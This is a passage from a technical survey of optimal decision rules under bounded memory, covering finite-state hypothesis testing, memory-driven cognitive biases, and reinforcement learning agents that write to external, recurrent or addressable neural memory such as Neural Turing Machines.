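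An agent that never leaves an end state does worse than one that leaves very rarely, because its memory shows only which end it reached first. With five states and a start in the middle, the agent that never leaves is wrong 31% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the one that leaves very rarely. A smaller chance of leaving is always better, as long as it stays above zero. For this reason, no rule generally achieves P* exactly, though some rules come as close as one likes.

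*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains why nothing can do better than the formula. When the memory states are ranked by how strongly they favor one hypothesis, a single signal can separate the odds in neighboring states by a factor of at most γ, so the odds in the first and last of m states can differ by a factor of at most γᵐ⁻¹. With four states and γ = 2.25, that limit is 2.25³, or about 11.4, which gives odds of 3.375 to 1 in each direction when split evenly.

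Randomizing can save an agent the memory it would need for counting. An agent that wants to wait for about 100 tails can count them, which takes memory, or it can leave its current state with probability 1/100 at each tail, which takes none. Across problems, the saving has no upper limit. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any memory size there are problems in which every deterministic rule is barely better than a guess, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. For any one problem, the saving is limited. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proves that a fixed number of extra bits lets a deterministic rule beat the best random one, however large the memory is. One such deterministic rule changes its guess only after a long unbroken run of heads or tails, which is rare but strong evidence.

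The limit on accuracy also depends on the agent not knowing the time. An agent with an outside clock can look for runs of heads and runs of tails in alternating blocks of flips that grow longer on a schedule. If the blocks grow at the right rate, runs of the wrong kind eventually stop appearing, and the error goes to zero with only three memory states. But the clock stores information for the agent, which would need unlimited memory to keep its own clock.

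### When the signals can stop at any time

The economist Andrea Wilson turned this into a model of human judgment. In Wilson (2003), *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, the signals stop with a small probability η in each period, and the agent must then act on whatever its memory contains. The 2014 version, published under the same title, describes the problem as a game of imperfect recall, in which a new player controls each memory state in each period and all the players have the same goal. Each player knows the current memory state and the new signal but not the history, and must infer what the state means from how often each possible truth would lead to it.

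Under an optimal rule, no player can gain by deviating alone (the "person-by-person" condition from team theory). This isn't obvious, because an agent with imperfect recall can want to abandon the plan that was best in advance. With a known deadline, for example, the agent might be able to infer something about the time left from its memory state. Wilson's result relies on a constant chance of stopping and on rewards that don't shrink with delay.

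When η is small, the best rule looks like Hellman and Cover's. The agent moves one step at a time through the middle states and leaves the extreme states with a small probability. That probability falls more slowly than η. Liu and Miao (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality*, put it on the order of the square root of η. If the signals stop once in 10,000 periods on average, the chance of leaving would be on the order of one in 100, so the agent still has time to change sides repeatedly.

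With five memory states and the same coin, the agent's beliefs are as follows:

| Memory state | As if it remembered | Belief that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 tails | 16.5% |
| 2 | 1 head, 3 tails | 31% |
| 3 | 2 heads, 2 tails | 50% |
| 4 | 3 heads, 1 tail | 69% |
| 5 | 4 heads | 83.5% |

Several well-known biases follow from this table and the rule for leaving the extremes:

- **Sticking to extreme views.** In state 5 the agent is only 83.5% sure, yet it ignores almost all contrary evidence. An agent with perfect recall also stops responding eventually, but only when it is nearly certain.
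- **Order effects.** Starting from the middle, two heads and then two tails leave the agent in state 5, while two tails and then two heads leave it in state 1. The evidence is the same and balances out. Over a long enough series, early signals lose their influence and the latest ones matter most.
- **Polarization.** One person starts in state 2 and another in state 4, and both see tails, heads, heads, tails. The first drops to state 1 and most likely stays there. The second goes down to 3, up to 5 and most likely stays there. Both become more convinced of what they already believed.
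- **Over- and underconfidence.** One head moves the agent from 50% to 69%, although a single head justifies only 60%. Ten heads in a row justify 98%, but the agent can't go above 83.5%.

The jump to 69% is too large for an agent that has just started. But the agent doesn't know how long it has been watching, and 69% is the right belief on average over all the times it will be in state 4.

Wilson also allows signals of different strengths and finds that the agent should respond only to the strongest signal in each direction. Suppose half the signals are right 80% of the time and the other half 60%. An agent with five memory states that responds to all of them is wrong about 3.3% of the time in the long run, even if it rarely leaves the two extreme states. If it ignores the weaker half, it is wrong about 0.4% of the time, because each move between states then reflects stronger evidence. The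 agent loses almost nothing by waiting for strong signals when the decision is far away, but it should be less selective if the decision might come soon.

Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, tested how much depends on that long wait by solving cases in which one signal nearly proves one of the answers. The agent should still ignore sufficiently weak signals, whatever the chance of stopping, but it should no longer always move step by step. After the nearly conclusive signal, it should jump straight to the lowest memory state and never leave, even though later signals could show that it was wrong.

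### Choosing when to stop, and whom to trust

In *Learning with Limited Memory* (Chatterjee and Hu, 2021), the agent decides when it has seen enough, and delay reduces its reward. In one case, which resembles product testing, a failed test proves that the product is faulty, while a pass only makes a fault less likely. An agent with enough memory counts passes and approves the product when the count is high enough. If it has too little memory to keep this count, it should respond to each pass only some of the time.

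Suppose a faulty product fails half its tests and the tester cannot count. A deterministic tester can either approve after the first pass, which lets through half of the faulty products, or never approve anything. A tester who approves with probability 1/100 after each pass lets through only about 1% of them, but must test a good product 100 times on average. Chatterjee and Hu prove that an agent with a single state for undecided cases can get arbitrarily close to the perfect-memory reward if it is patient enough.

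Their other main case needs no randomness. If a signal for one answer is almost as strong as a signal for the other, the best finite memory treats them as equal, so one signal of each kind cancel out. Tracking the small difference would make the updating far more complicated, and the simple rule stays optimal even when somewhat larger memories are available. They compare it to Benjamin Franklin's advice to list the pros and cons of a choice and cross out those of similar weight.

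The signals so far have been neutral, but Liu and Miao consider a sender who wants a particular answer and can stop supplying evidence at any time. The sender can exploit an agent that follows Wilson's or Hellman and Cover's rule by waiting until its memory favors the desired answer and then stopping. The best defense is to make both extreme states permanent, so that the agent commits once it reaches one of them. The agent then does exactly as well as one with one fewer memory state facing neutral signals. For the coin, the error of an agent with eight states would rise from 0.055 to 0.081.

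### When the truth can change

Rare exits from the extreme states make sense only if the truth stays the same for a long time. In *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, Monte and Said (2013) study a firm that decides each period whether to make a product while demand switches between high and low. Sales are a noisy signal of demand. Monte and Said look for the best rule that treats high and low demand symmetrically and never moves against the latest signal.

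With two memory states, the best rule is deterministic and stores only the latest signal, however noisy the signals are and however often demand changes. In practice the firm repeats its last decision if it worked and switches if it didn't. With three states, the best rule depends on how often the truth changes. For signals that are right 60% of the time, their formulas give:

| Chance of a change in each period | Best use of three memory states |
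|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Move one step at a time, and leave the extremes at random |
| About 10% to 16% | Move one step at a time, with no randomness |
| Above about 16% | Use only two states |

If the chance of a change is 1%, the agent should leave an extreme state after 29% of contrary signals. Above 24%, two memory states do as well as perfect recall, because anything older than the latest signal can't change the decision. Between 16% and 24%, perfect recall would do better than two states, but a third state adds nothing because the harm from responding more slowly to a change would outweigh the benefit of filtering out more noise. A fourth state can still help up to about 18.5%, so an agent that added memory one state at a time could stop at two when four would be better.

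### Paying for information instead of states

A fixed number of memory states is a hard limit, and the agent may as well use every state. Another approach is to penalize the information that the memory carries. This is usually measured by mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. The memory can then take any number of values and still incur only a small penalty if it is noisy.

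In the example of the one-bit note, the agent should store *a* exactly if the only limit is the number of memory states. But if each bit of information carries a penalty of 0.4, an exact copy adds only 0.35 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.4, so it is worse than storing nothing. A copy that is right 77% of the time carries about 0.22 bits, which adds 0.19 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.09. The agent now does best with a noisy copy, which would have had no advantage under the first limit.

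Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, apply this kind of cost to forecasting. Their agent predicts a series of numbers that fluctuates around an unknown average. It sees the current number exactly but knows the past only through a noisy memory, formed from its previous memory and the number it saw one period earlier. The agent chooses how to combine these two and how much noise to allow, to balance the cost of memory against the error in its estimate of the average. A window of recent numbers is one possible memory in this model, but not the best one.

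The forecasts overreact to recent news because the agent sees only the latest number clearly. Suppose each number is an independent draw around the average. An agent with perfect memory gives the 101st number about 1% of the weight in its estimate. If the agent's memory is only as informative as four past numbers, the newest one gets a fifth of the weight no matter how long the agent has been watching, so the estimate never stops fluctuating. A number 10 points above the average then raises the next forecast by 2 points, when the forecast should hardly move.

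The overreaction is weaker when each number closely resembles the one before, because a good forecast should then follow the latest number anyway and the estimated average matters less. Models of "rational inattention" don't produce this pattern. They usually penalize an agent for observing the world but not for remembering its past thoughts.

### How well the theories fit people

The costly-memory model's best quantitative match is with a laboratory experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people forecast computer-generated series. They overreacted most when the numbers were independent of each other, as the model predicts. With parameters chosen to fit these known results, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues can also roughly reproduce the measured amount of overreaction. Sung (2021), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, adds noise in how people perceive current information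 and finds the combined model consistent with patterns in professional surveys that standard models of costly attention can't explain.

The evidence for Wilson's model is less direct. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read the same studies on whether it deters crime, and nearly everyone became more convinced of their original view. A small memory can produce this result, but in Wilson's own example with four reports, both people move further apart in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, one moves and the other ends up where they started. The experimenters instead proposed that people interpret new evidence so as to protect what they already believe, which requires no limit on memory. Chatterjee and Hu cite more direct evidence, an experiment by Banovetz and Oprea that supports modeling people as finite automata,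 but it doesn't show that people choose the best automaton for their memory size.

Other theories explain many of the same biases without an optimal memory. Rabin and Schrag assume that people misread evidence that conflicts with their current view. Mullainathan assumes that people more easily recall events that resemble the present or have often come to mind before. Fuster and colleagues suggest that forecasters use models that are too simple, but Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues object that this predicts no overreaction to very simple series, where the experiment found the most. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) assumes that people recall a random subset of their experiences. This also makes them respond too little to large samples, as Wilson's agent does, so we can't tell from that bias alone whether people choose what to remember.

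## Agents that learn to write to an external memory

The best rule for using a small memory depends on facts such as how strong each signal is and how often the truth changes. An agent that doesn't know these facts has to learn what to store by trial and error. Reinforcement learning addresses this kind of problem. The agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, often without a model of its environment.

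### Memory bits as actions

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) treats writing to memory as an action. The agent sees a few memory bits along with each observation, and its actions include setting and clearing those bits. It learns with a standard algorithm for memoryless policies. They compare this to leaving a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work. The person changes what they will see later, so they can then respond to what is in front of them.

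A designer can add the bits to the agent's actions in two ways:

- Add a separate action for changing each bit. An agent with four ordinary actions and three bits then has 4 + 3 = 7 actions, but every change to a bit takes up a step.
- Combine each ordinary action with each possible content of the memory. The same agent then has 4 × 2³ = 32 actions, but it can act and write in a single step.

The memory-augmented problem uses the combined set of actions. Peshkin and colleagues mostly favor separate actions because the combined set grows so fast. Separate actions discourage writing to memory, since each write delays the reward, but the designer can correct for this by not discounting the steps spent writing.

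The main test is the load-unload problem. A cart starts at the unloading end of a track with five locations, drives to the loading end, and earns a reward when it returns. It can't sense whether it is carrying a load, so each location looks the same on the way out and on the way back. A cart with no memory and a fixed rule never finishes the trip, because the rule that sends it toward the loading end also turns it around on the way back. One bit of memory is enough to solve the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading end and drives right while it is set, then clears the bit at the loading end and drives left while it is clear.

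Peshkin and colleagues compared two algorithms, both of which judge actions by the total reward for the trip. SARSA(1) moves the estimated value of every action the cart took toward the reward that followed it. VAPS(1), which they simplified from a method by Baird and Moore, adjusts each action in proportion to

(times the cart took the action) − (times its policy would have predicted)

With one bit of memory and 1,000 practice trips, most runs of both algorithms learned the shortest solution, which takes nine steps. That count fits four moves each way plus one step to change the bit. A few runs found this solution but later lost it.

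When the track had a second loading location where picking up a load led to a penalty, VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy and SARSA(1) did not. Even a cart with a good policy sometimes goes to that location while exploring, and SARSA(1) then lowers the value of every action on the trip. Suppose the cart makes the wrong turn 5% of the time and takes each of its other actions 95% of the time. VAPS(1) gives the wrong turn a weight of 0.95 and each other action a weight of 0.05, so the wrong turn gets 19 times as much of the penalty as each other action. Peshkin and colleagues designed this version of the task to show such a difference, so we can't tell from it how often the difference matters.

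### A shortcut that isn't there

Both algorithms worked best when their updates used the actual reward, once it arrived. Many popular methods, including Q-learning, update after every step using an estimate of the next situation's value. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain why this goes wrong when the agent writes its own memory.

In their recall task, the agent earns a reward for doing actions 1, 2 and 3 in order. Suppose it already follows the best policy, in which its memory holds the last action it took. With a discount factor of 0.95, one-step learning produces these values:

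1. With 2 in memory, doing 3 is worth 1, because under this policy the agent has 2 in memory only after doing both 1 and 2.
2. With 1 in memory, doing 2 and saving it is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.
3. With the memory empty, doing 1 and saving it is worth 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.
4. With the memory empty, doing 2 and saving it also leads to a memory that contains 2, so the estimate is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

The last value should be 0, because an agent that starts with action 2 can't earn the reward. But 0.95 is more than 0.9025, so Q-learning switches to starting with action 2. In the experiment, it kept switching between the best policy and one that earned zero.

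Binary memory creates more of these false shortcuts, because the agent can write anything at any time. In another task, the agent has to reach a cookie while a force pushes it down. A button turns the force off. The agent can't see whether the force is on, but one bit of memory is enough to record it. If the agent writes "off" before pressing the button, however, one-step learning values its position as if the force were off. Neither Q-learning nor a method that looked five steps ahead could reliably solve the task with one freely writable bit.

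Looking further ahead helps because the estimate then includes more of the actual rewards. On the cookie task, a method that looked 20 steps ahead did far better than the one that looked five. A larger memory can also remove a shortcut. If the agent in the recall task can save two actions, a memory that contains only 2 no longer looks like one that contains 1 and 2.

### Why accurate values are not enough

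Suppose the agent knows exactly what each action is worth under its current policy. In a fully observed problem, it can switch to the highest-valued action in every state at once and never do worse. With a memory, the value of an action is an average over the hidden states the agent might be in:

q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o) q(s, a)

Here o includes the memory state. The weights P(s | o) depend on how the agent writes to memory, so a large change in the policy can make the values outdated.

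In the one-bit note example, suppose the agent stores *a* but answers questions about *a* with the opposite of the stored bit, which earns 0.15. It can raise its reward to 0.85 by changing only its writing rule, so that it stores the opposite of *a*, or only its reading rule, so that it stops flipping the bit. If it makes both changes, it stores the opposite of *a*, reads it as *a*, and earns 0.15 again. If it instead makes each change independently 10% of the time, it gets 18% of the questions about *a* right and earns about 0.28. Small steps like this hardly affect the weights, so they improve the policy, but they may lead only to a local optimum.

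Ample memory doesn't prevent this. Toro Icarte and colleagues' proof uses a task in which the agent chooses two actions in a row from 0, 1, 2 and 3. Doing 0 and then 2 earns the highest reward, 1, but doing 2 after any other first action earns −0.5 or −5. Action 3 always earns a positive reward as the second action, with a maximum of 0.75 when it follows 1.

The agent starts by choosing everything at random, including what it writes, so its memory contains no information about its first action. Taking action 2 second then earns an average of (1 − 0.5 − 5 − 5)/4, or about −2.4, while taking action 3 second earns about 0.56. The agent therefore learns to take action 3 second and action 1, the best action before it, first, which earns 0.75. To do better, it would have to start with action 0, record that it had done so, and respond to that record with action 2, but none of these changes helps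 without the others. Two bits of memory are enough to represent the best policy, but the proof holds for any number of bits, because extra bits filled at random are just as uninformative.

### A buffer of real observations

Toro Icarte and colleagues' solution restricts what the agent can write. The memory is a list with k places. At each step the agent chooses whether to push its current observation onto the list, and pushing onto a full list removes the oldest entry. A second version saves the observation together with the action.

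| Memory with k = 6 | What the agent can write at each step | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Binary memory | Any pattern of six bits | 64 |
| Fixed window | The latest observation, automatically | 1 |
| Observation buffer | The latest observation or nothing | 2 |
| Observation-action buffer | The latest observation and action, or nothing | 2 |

The agent can't record an event that never happened, and it has only two choices however long the list is. Unlike a fixed window, the buffer can hold an observation indefinitely. In the four-action task above, an agent that could save one observation-action pair found the best policy because its memory could only contain an action it had actually taken.

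They tested these memories with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, and compared them with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent neural network. The results differed by type of task:

- In two tasks, the agent moved between rooms through a hallway that looked the same on every visit. In one, it pressed a button and then searched two rooms for a cookie. Agents with six-place buffers solved both tasks, while the LSTM did no better than acting at random.
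- In two grid worlds designed to test memory, three-place buffers reached good solutions on every run. About half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies.
- In the Atari game Pong, the buffer of observations did about as well as a fixed window, which is nearly all the memory that game requires. In Seaquest it beat the LSTM.

Training with the observation buffer was also 1.06 to 9.85 times faster than with the LSTM on ordinary processors. The version that also saved actions was slower than the LSTM on the Atari games and performed poorly on them with PPO.

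The restriction prevents the agent from combining observations into something shorter. One freely writable bit is enough for the color-matching task, but a buffer needs two places. The agent also can't delete an outdated entry without pushing new ones. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which old cues expire and new ones replace them. Agents that learned what to forget did better on these tasks than agents with rigidly structured memories.

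### What followed

Researchers have since found better ways to train a memory, so the 2020 comparison with LSTMs is now mainly of historical interest. Allen and colleagues turned the error in one-step values into a signal that memory is missing. In their T-shaped maze, the agent sees blue or red at the start, walks down a uniform corridor and has to turn up for blue or down for red. If it ignores the color and turns up two-thirds of the time, it reaches the goal on 2/3 of the trips that start with blue, leaving discounting aside. But a one-step estimate for blue comes from the corridor, which looks the same after either color, so it equals the average over both colors, 1/2. If the agent stores the color, the one-step estimate matches the actual success rate.

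They prove that this gap is always zero when the current observation reveals everything relevant, and that if any policy has a gap, almost every policy does. Some other problems have no gap under any policy. In the color-matching task, for example, both methods give every observation an average reward of zero. Giving the agent one bit of memory that it writes at random is usually enough to produce a gap.

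Allen and colleagues also used the gap to train the memory, adding it as a penalty while training recurrent networks on four large tasks, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. On all four, networks trained with the penalty did significantly better than the same kind without it. On the larger of two rock-collecting tasks, the network without the penalty learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved. The weak LSTM results of 2020 may therefore be due as much to how the networks learned as to the kind of memory they had.

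Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, emphasizes the learning method even more. In a control problem simple enough to solve exactly, the learner ends up far from a good policy it could have represented. Giving it a memory of past observations doesn't help, but making it look further ahead does.

*MomentMem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the choice between saving an observation and ignoring it, this time in robotics. A vision-language model receives recent camera frames and those already in memory, and outputs yes or no on whether to save the current frame. A second model moves the robot, using the saved frames and the current camera view. The tasks depend on details that are visible only briefly, such as where a light flashed.

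This system succeeded 49.9% of the time on average across nine simulated tasks, compared with 18.2% for the best competing method and 7.0% for a robot with no memory. On a real robot, it completed 31 of 60 trials, compared with 16 for the strongest competing method.

The part that saves frames learns from demonstrations rather than from reward. The demonstrations mark the period when each important detail is visible, so training doesn't have to determine which write led to a later success. Success fell to 6.9% when each detail had only one "correct" frame instead of a period, and to 19.0% when the model was trained only with perfect memories, not with ones containing its own mistakes. A model with a good memory may still use it poorly. On a texture-matching task, the second model's internal signals identified each texture almost perfectly but barely indicated which ones matched.

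*KEMO* (2026) compares ways of choosing frames more directly, keeping the rest of the robot's system fixed. The robot succeeded in 3 of 12 trials when it saved frames when something changed, compared with 1 when it saved the most recent frames and none when it saved evenly spaced ones. That agrees with the case against fixed windows, but 12 trials are too few to show much.

Memory actions have also spread to language models. *AtomMem* (2026) describes an agent whose actions include creating, reading, updating and deleting records. Unlike Peshkin and colleagues' agent, it doesn't automatically see everything it has stored, so reading is also a decision. Assigning credit is still difficult because, when an agent rewrites its notes, some of its later success comes from what the notes already contained. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) corrects for this inherited value, which reduced the variance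 of the learning signal by about 25% in one test.

### Memory held in the world

Peshkin and colleagues gave their agent bits whose only purpose was storage. But an agent's surroundings can also hold information about its past, as footprints in snow do. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds a page with a folded corner knows that she once saw it unfolded.

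Their main theorem says that a history containing an artifact can lose an observation without becoming any less informative about what the agent will see next. Let H be the history, H′ the same history without the earlier observation X, and O the next observation. Then

I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; X | H′)

where I is mutual information. The artifact is still in H′ and already reveals X, so the last term is zero. With k artifacts that each reveal a different observation, the agent can drop k observations.

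The proof requires the artifact to determine what the agent saw at one specific earlier step. A folded corner shows that the page was once unfolded, but not when. The theorem also counts observations in a history, not the bits that a good policy needs. If the agent would never have used the dropped observation, the artifact doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

The experiments measure something different again. Martin and colleagues had agents learn to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each with a faint pattern of its own. The agents responded only to their current view and kept no record of the past, so "memory" here means the number of adjustable weights they used to learn the value of each action. The test for external memory is whether an agent that can see artifacts does at least as well as one with more weights that can't. These are the average total rewards for the simpler of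 two kinds of agent, over 30 runs:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

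With the shortest path in view, an agent with 16 weights earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights and no path. This shows that the right surroundings can replace internal capacity. But the researchers drew that path, so it works more as a guide than as a record of anything the agent did. The landmarks weren't records either, and they may have helped by making places easier to tell apart.

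Only the fading trail came from the agent's own past, and its effect was smaller. An agent with 256 weights and a trail beat one with 400 weights and no trail, but not one with 576. Even without a trail, the agent with 256 weights scored slightly higher than the one with 400, so the trail may not explain the whole difference. The agent also didn't choose to leave the trail, which appeared wherever it went. Martin and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn to make such marks on purpose. The load-unload cart did learn to write on purpose, but it used bits its designers had provided for storage.

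### Where an agent's memory ends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a chosen frame of reference, including where the boundary between the system and its surroundings is drawn. For limiting or measuring an agent's memory, a test based on function is more useful than one based on location. Something can serve as memory if the agent's actions can change it, the change lasts, and the agent can observe it later. The breeder's chalk mark meets these conditions, even though it is on the pen rather than in his head.

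Suppose the load-unload cart has no memory bits, but there is a gate at the loading end that it can leave open and can see from anywhere on the track. The cart can drive right while the gate is closed, open it on arrival, and drive left while it is open. Limiting the cart to zero bits of internal memory therefore does not prevent it from remembering. If the POMDP includes the gate in its state and observation, the calculation is still correct, because the best policy with zero bits already uses the gate. If the designer leaves the gate out of the model, the cart will seem to need a memory bit when it does not.

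The same policy fails if someone else closes the gate or fog hides it. Memory states in the augmented problem don't have these weaknesses. A designer who relies on a record in the world therefore has to model how it fades, who else can alter it, and where the agent can read it.

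## Read and write operations inside neural networks

The load-unload cart wrote to its memory by choosing among a few discrete values. A recurrent neural network instead carries a list of real numbers from step to step and recalculates the whole list whenever an observation arrives. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write this as

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ) and yₜ = R(hₜ)

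The hidden vector h is the memory state. The update f is the writing rule, and R, which turns h into an action, is the reading rule. The update comes before the read, so the latest observation can affect the action immediately.

The read and write rules both consist of adjustable weights, and training normally changes them together. Backpropagation works backwards through every update to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the later outputs. Training can therefore take into account how a write affects an output 100 steps later. The designer chooses the length of the memory vector but not what any number in it means.

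### Gates and fading values

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common kind of recurrent network, calculates its new hidden vector in two steps:

h̃ₜ = tanh(W oₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The first line produces a candidate, h̃, with entries between −1 and 1. W, U and b are weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates r and z are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the observation and the old hidden vector. The reset gate r determines how much of the old vector enters the candidate, and the update gate z determines how much of the candidate replaces the old vector.

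Suppose one entry holds the value 1, and the candidate for that entry is 0 at every later step. The entry shrinks by a factor of 1 − z each time:

| Update gate at every step | Value left after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 |

The gate can change from step to step. In the T-shaped maze, it can be near 1 when the color appears and near 0 in the corridor, so the network stores the color in one step and then keeps it.

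The same arithmetic makes this behavior hard for the network to learn. With the gates held fixed, the training signal passed back from step 100 to the write shrinks by the same factor as the value, so a new network with gates near 0.5 gets almost no signal. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, explain how the older LSTM design reduces this problem. Its core update is x(t + 1) = x(t) + g × i(t), where i is the input and g is a gate. Nothing multiplies x(t), so neither the stored value nor the training signal fades. Most LSTMs also have a forget gate that can shrink x(t) when the information is out of date.

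An agent can sometimes perform well without learning the writing rule. Wang and colleagues froze the weights of recurrent networks at random values and trained the rest of the agent, including the layers that read the hidden vector. This reduced the number of weights to train by 47% to 70%, depending on the design. The agents could still recall observations from hundreds of steps earlier, and they matched fully trained agents on most tasks.

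A random update mixes past observations, but a trained reading rule can often recover the necessary information if the vector is large enough. The writing rule matters more when memory is tightly limited. In the one-bit note, a writing rule picked at random from the 16 possibilities earns 0.69 on average even with its best reading rule, compared with 0.85 for the best pair. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks.

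### Memory arrays with addresses

The number of weights in an LSTM grows with the square of its hidden vector's length, so training one with a large memory takes a lot of computation. Graves and colleagues separated storage from calculation in their Neural Turing Machine, which has a controller, an ordinary neural network, and a memory array with 128 rows of 20 numbers. With this design, adding rows to the memory does not increase the number of weights.

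At each step, the controller assigns every row i an attention weight w(i), and these add up to one. A read returns the weighted average of the rows:

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

A write first erases and then adds:

M̃(i) = M(i) × [1 − w(i)e]

M′(i) = M̃(i) + w(i)a

Here e contains numbers between 0 and 1 that specify what to erase, and a contains the numbers to add. Suppose the target row has an attention weight of 0.9 and holds the number 0.8, while a neighboring row has a weight of 0.1 and holds 0.5. If e is close to 1 and a is 0.2, the target becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the neighbor becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. Spreading the write across rows slightly damages the neighbor, but it also means that a small change in any weight has a small effect on the result, so backpropagation can adjust where the controller reads and writes as well as what it writes.

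The controller can find a row by content. It produces a key k and a strength β, and then

w(i) = exp(β × similarity of k and M(i)) ÷ the same expression summed over all rows

If one row has a similarity of 0.9 and two others each have 0.5, the first gets 43% of the attention when β is 1 and 96% when β is 10.

Addressing memory by content doesn't help when the controller has to read the next item in a list, whatever that item is. The controller can instead address by location, shifting the previous step's attention weights by one row. An imprecise shift might put 80% of the attention on the correct row and 10% on the row on each side. Squaring these weights and rescaling them raises the correct row's share to 97%, which stops the blur from building up over repeated shifts.

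Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random patterns. It could then copy a sequence of 120 with only a few errors, while an LSTM failed rapidly beyond 20. In another task, the networks received a list of items and had to output the one that followed a given item. The Neural Turing Machine learned this almost perfectly in about 30,000 examples, while the LSTM still made errors after a million.

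The Differentiable Neural Computer, which Wayne and Graves (2016) describe in *Differentiable neural computers*, also tracks which rows are in use, frees rows when it needs space, and links them in the order it wrote them. After training on random graphs, it answered questions about routes on the London Underground. It could also identify a great-uncle from a family tree that listed only parents, children and siblings.

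In all these tasks, the networks learned from correct answers. The Differentiable Neural Computer learned from reward in only one task, a block-moving puzzle. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016) reports that sequences of symbols specified the puzzle's changing goals. Later game agents such as MERLIN also combined a recurrent network with an external store of past experiences.

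### Soft writes and discrete writes

A soft read or write touches every row. With 128 rows of 20 numbers, that is 2,560 numbers each time, and with a million rows it would be 20 million. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) instead had the controller work at one position on a tape and move left, move right or stay, so the work per access doesn't depend on the length of the tape. But a position can't change by a small amount, so backpropagation can't adjust the moves. They trained the moves with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method closely related to the VAPS(1) rule that trained the load-unload cart, and still used backpropagation to train the contents.

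REINFORCE samples a move, waits for the total reward R, and changes the weights in proportion to

R × (slope of log p(move))

where p(move) is the probability the controller gave to that move. This is right on average, but single estimates are noisy. In the one-bit note, suppose a is 0, b is 1, and the agent answers every question with the stored bit but picks that bit at random. The true slope, with respect to the log-odds of storing 0, is 0.1. A single trial gives an estimate of 0.5, 0 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.34. It takes about 290 trials to bring the standard error down to a fifth of the true slope.

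Subtracting the average reward from R before each update cuts this to about 130 trials. In this small example, the subtraction removes all the noise from the random write, leaving only the noise from the random question. In a longer run, each move's estimate also includes noise from later moves, which is harder to remove.

| | Soft writes | Discrete writes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one access | Grows with the number of rows | The same for any number of rows |
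| Training signal | Backpropagation calculates the slope for each run | Policy gradients estimate the slope from sampled writes |
| Long delays | The computer must keep every intermediate step, and the signal can fade | The reward reaches early writes without fading, but with the noise of everything in between |

Zaremba and Sutskever needed several noise-reduction techniques and a curriculum that started with short sequences. Without the curriculum, the controller could not solve the harder tasks beyond a length of about five. An LSTM controller learned only two of the five main tasks, and the other three required a controller with built-in connections for copying symbols. Long addition remained too difficult. Only one of the five tasks, repeating a sequence backwards after a single pass, used the memory tape, so the results are more informative about learning to move along an input than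 about learning to store things. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) also trains discrete addresses with REINFORCE and adds three corrections for noise.

### Choosing at reading time

A transformer, the design behind most language models, stores a key and a value for every input in its window, so there is no choice of what to write. Selection happens during the read, when the model produces an output. The read is a weighted average, as in the Neural Turing Machine, with more weight on inputs whose keys match the current query.

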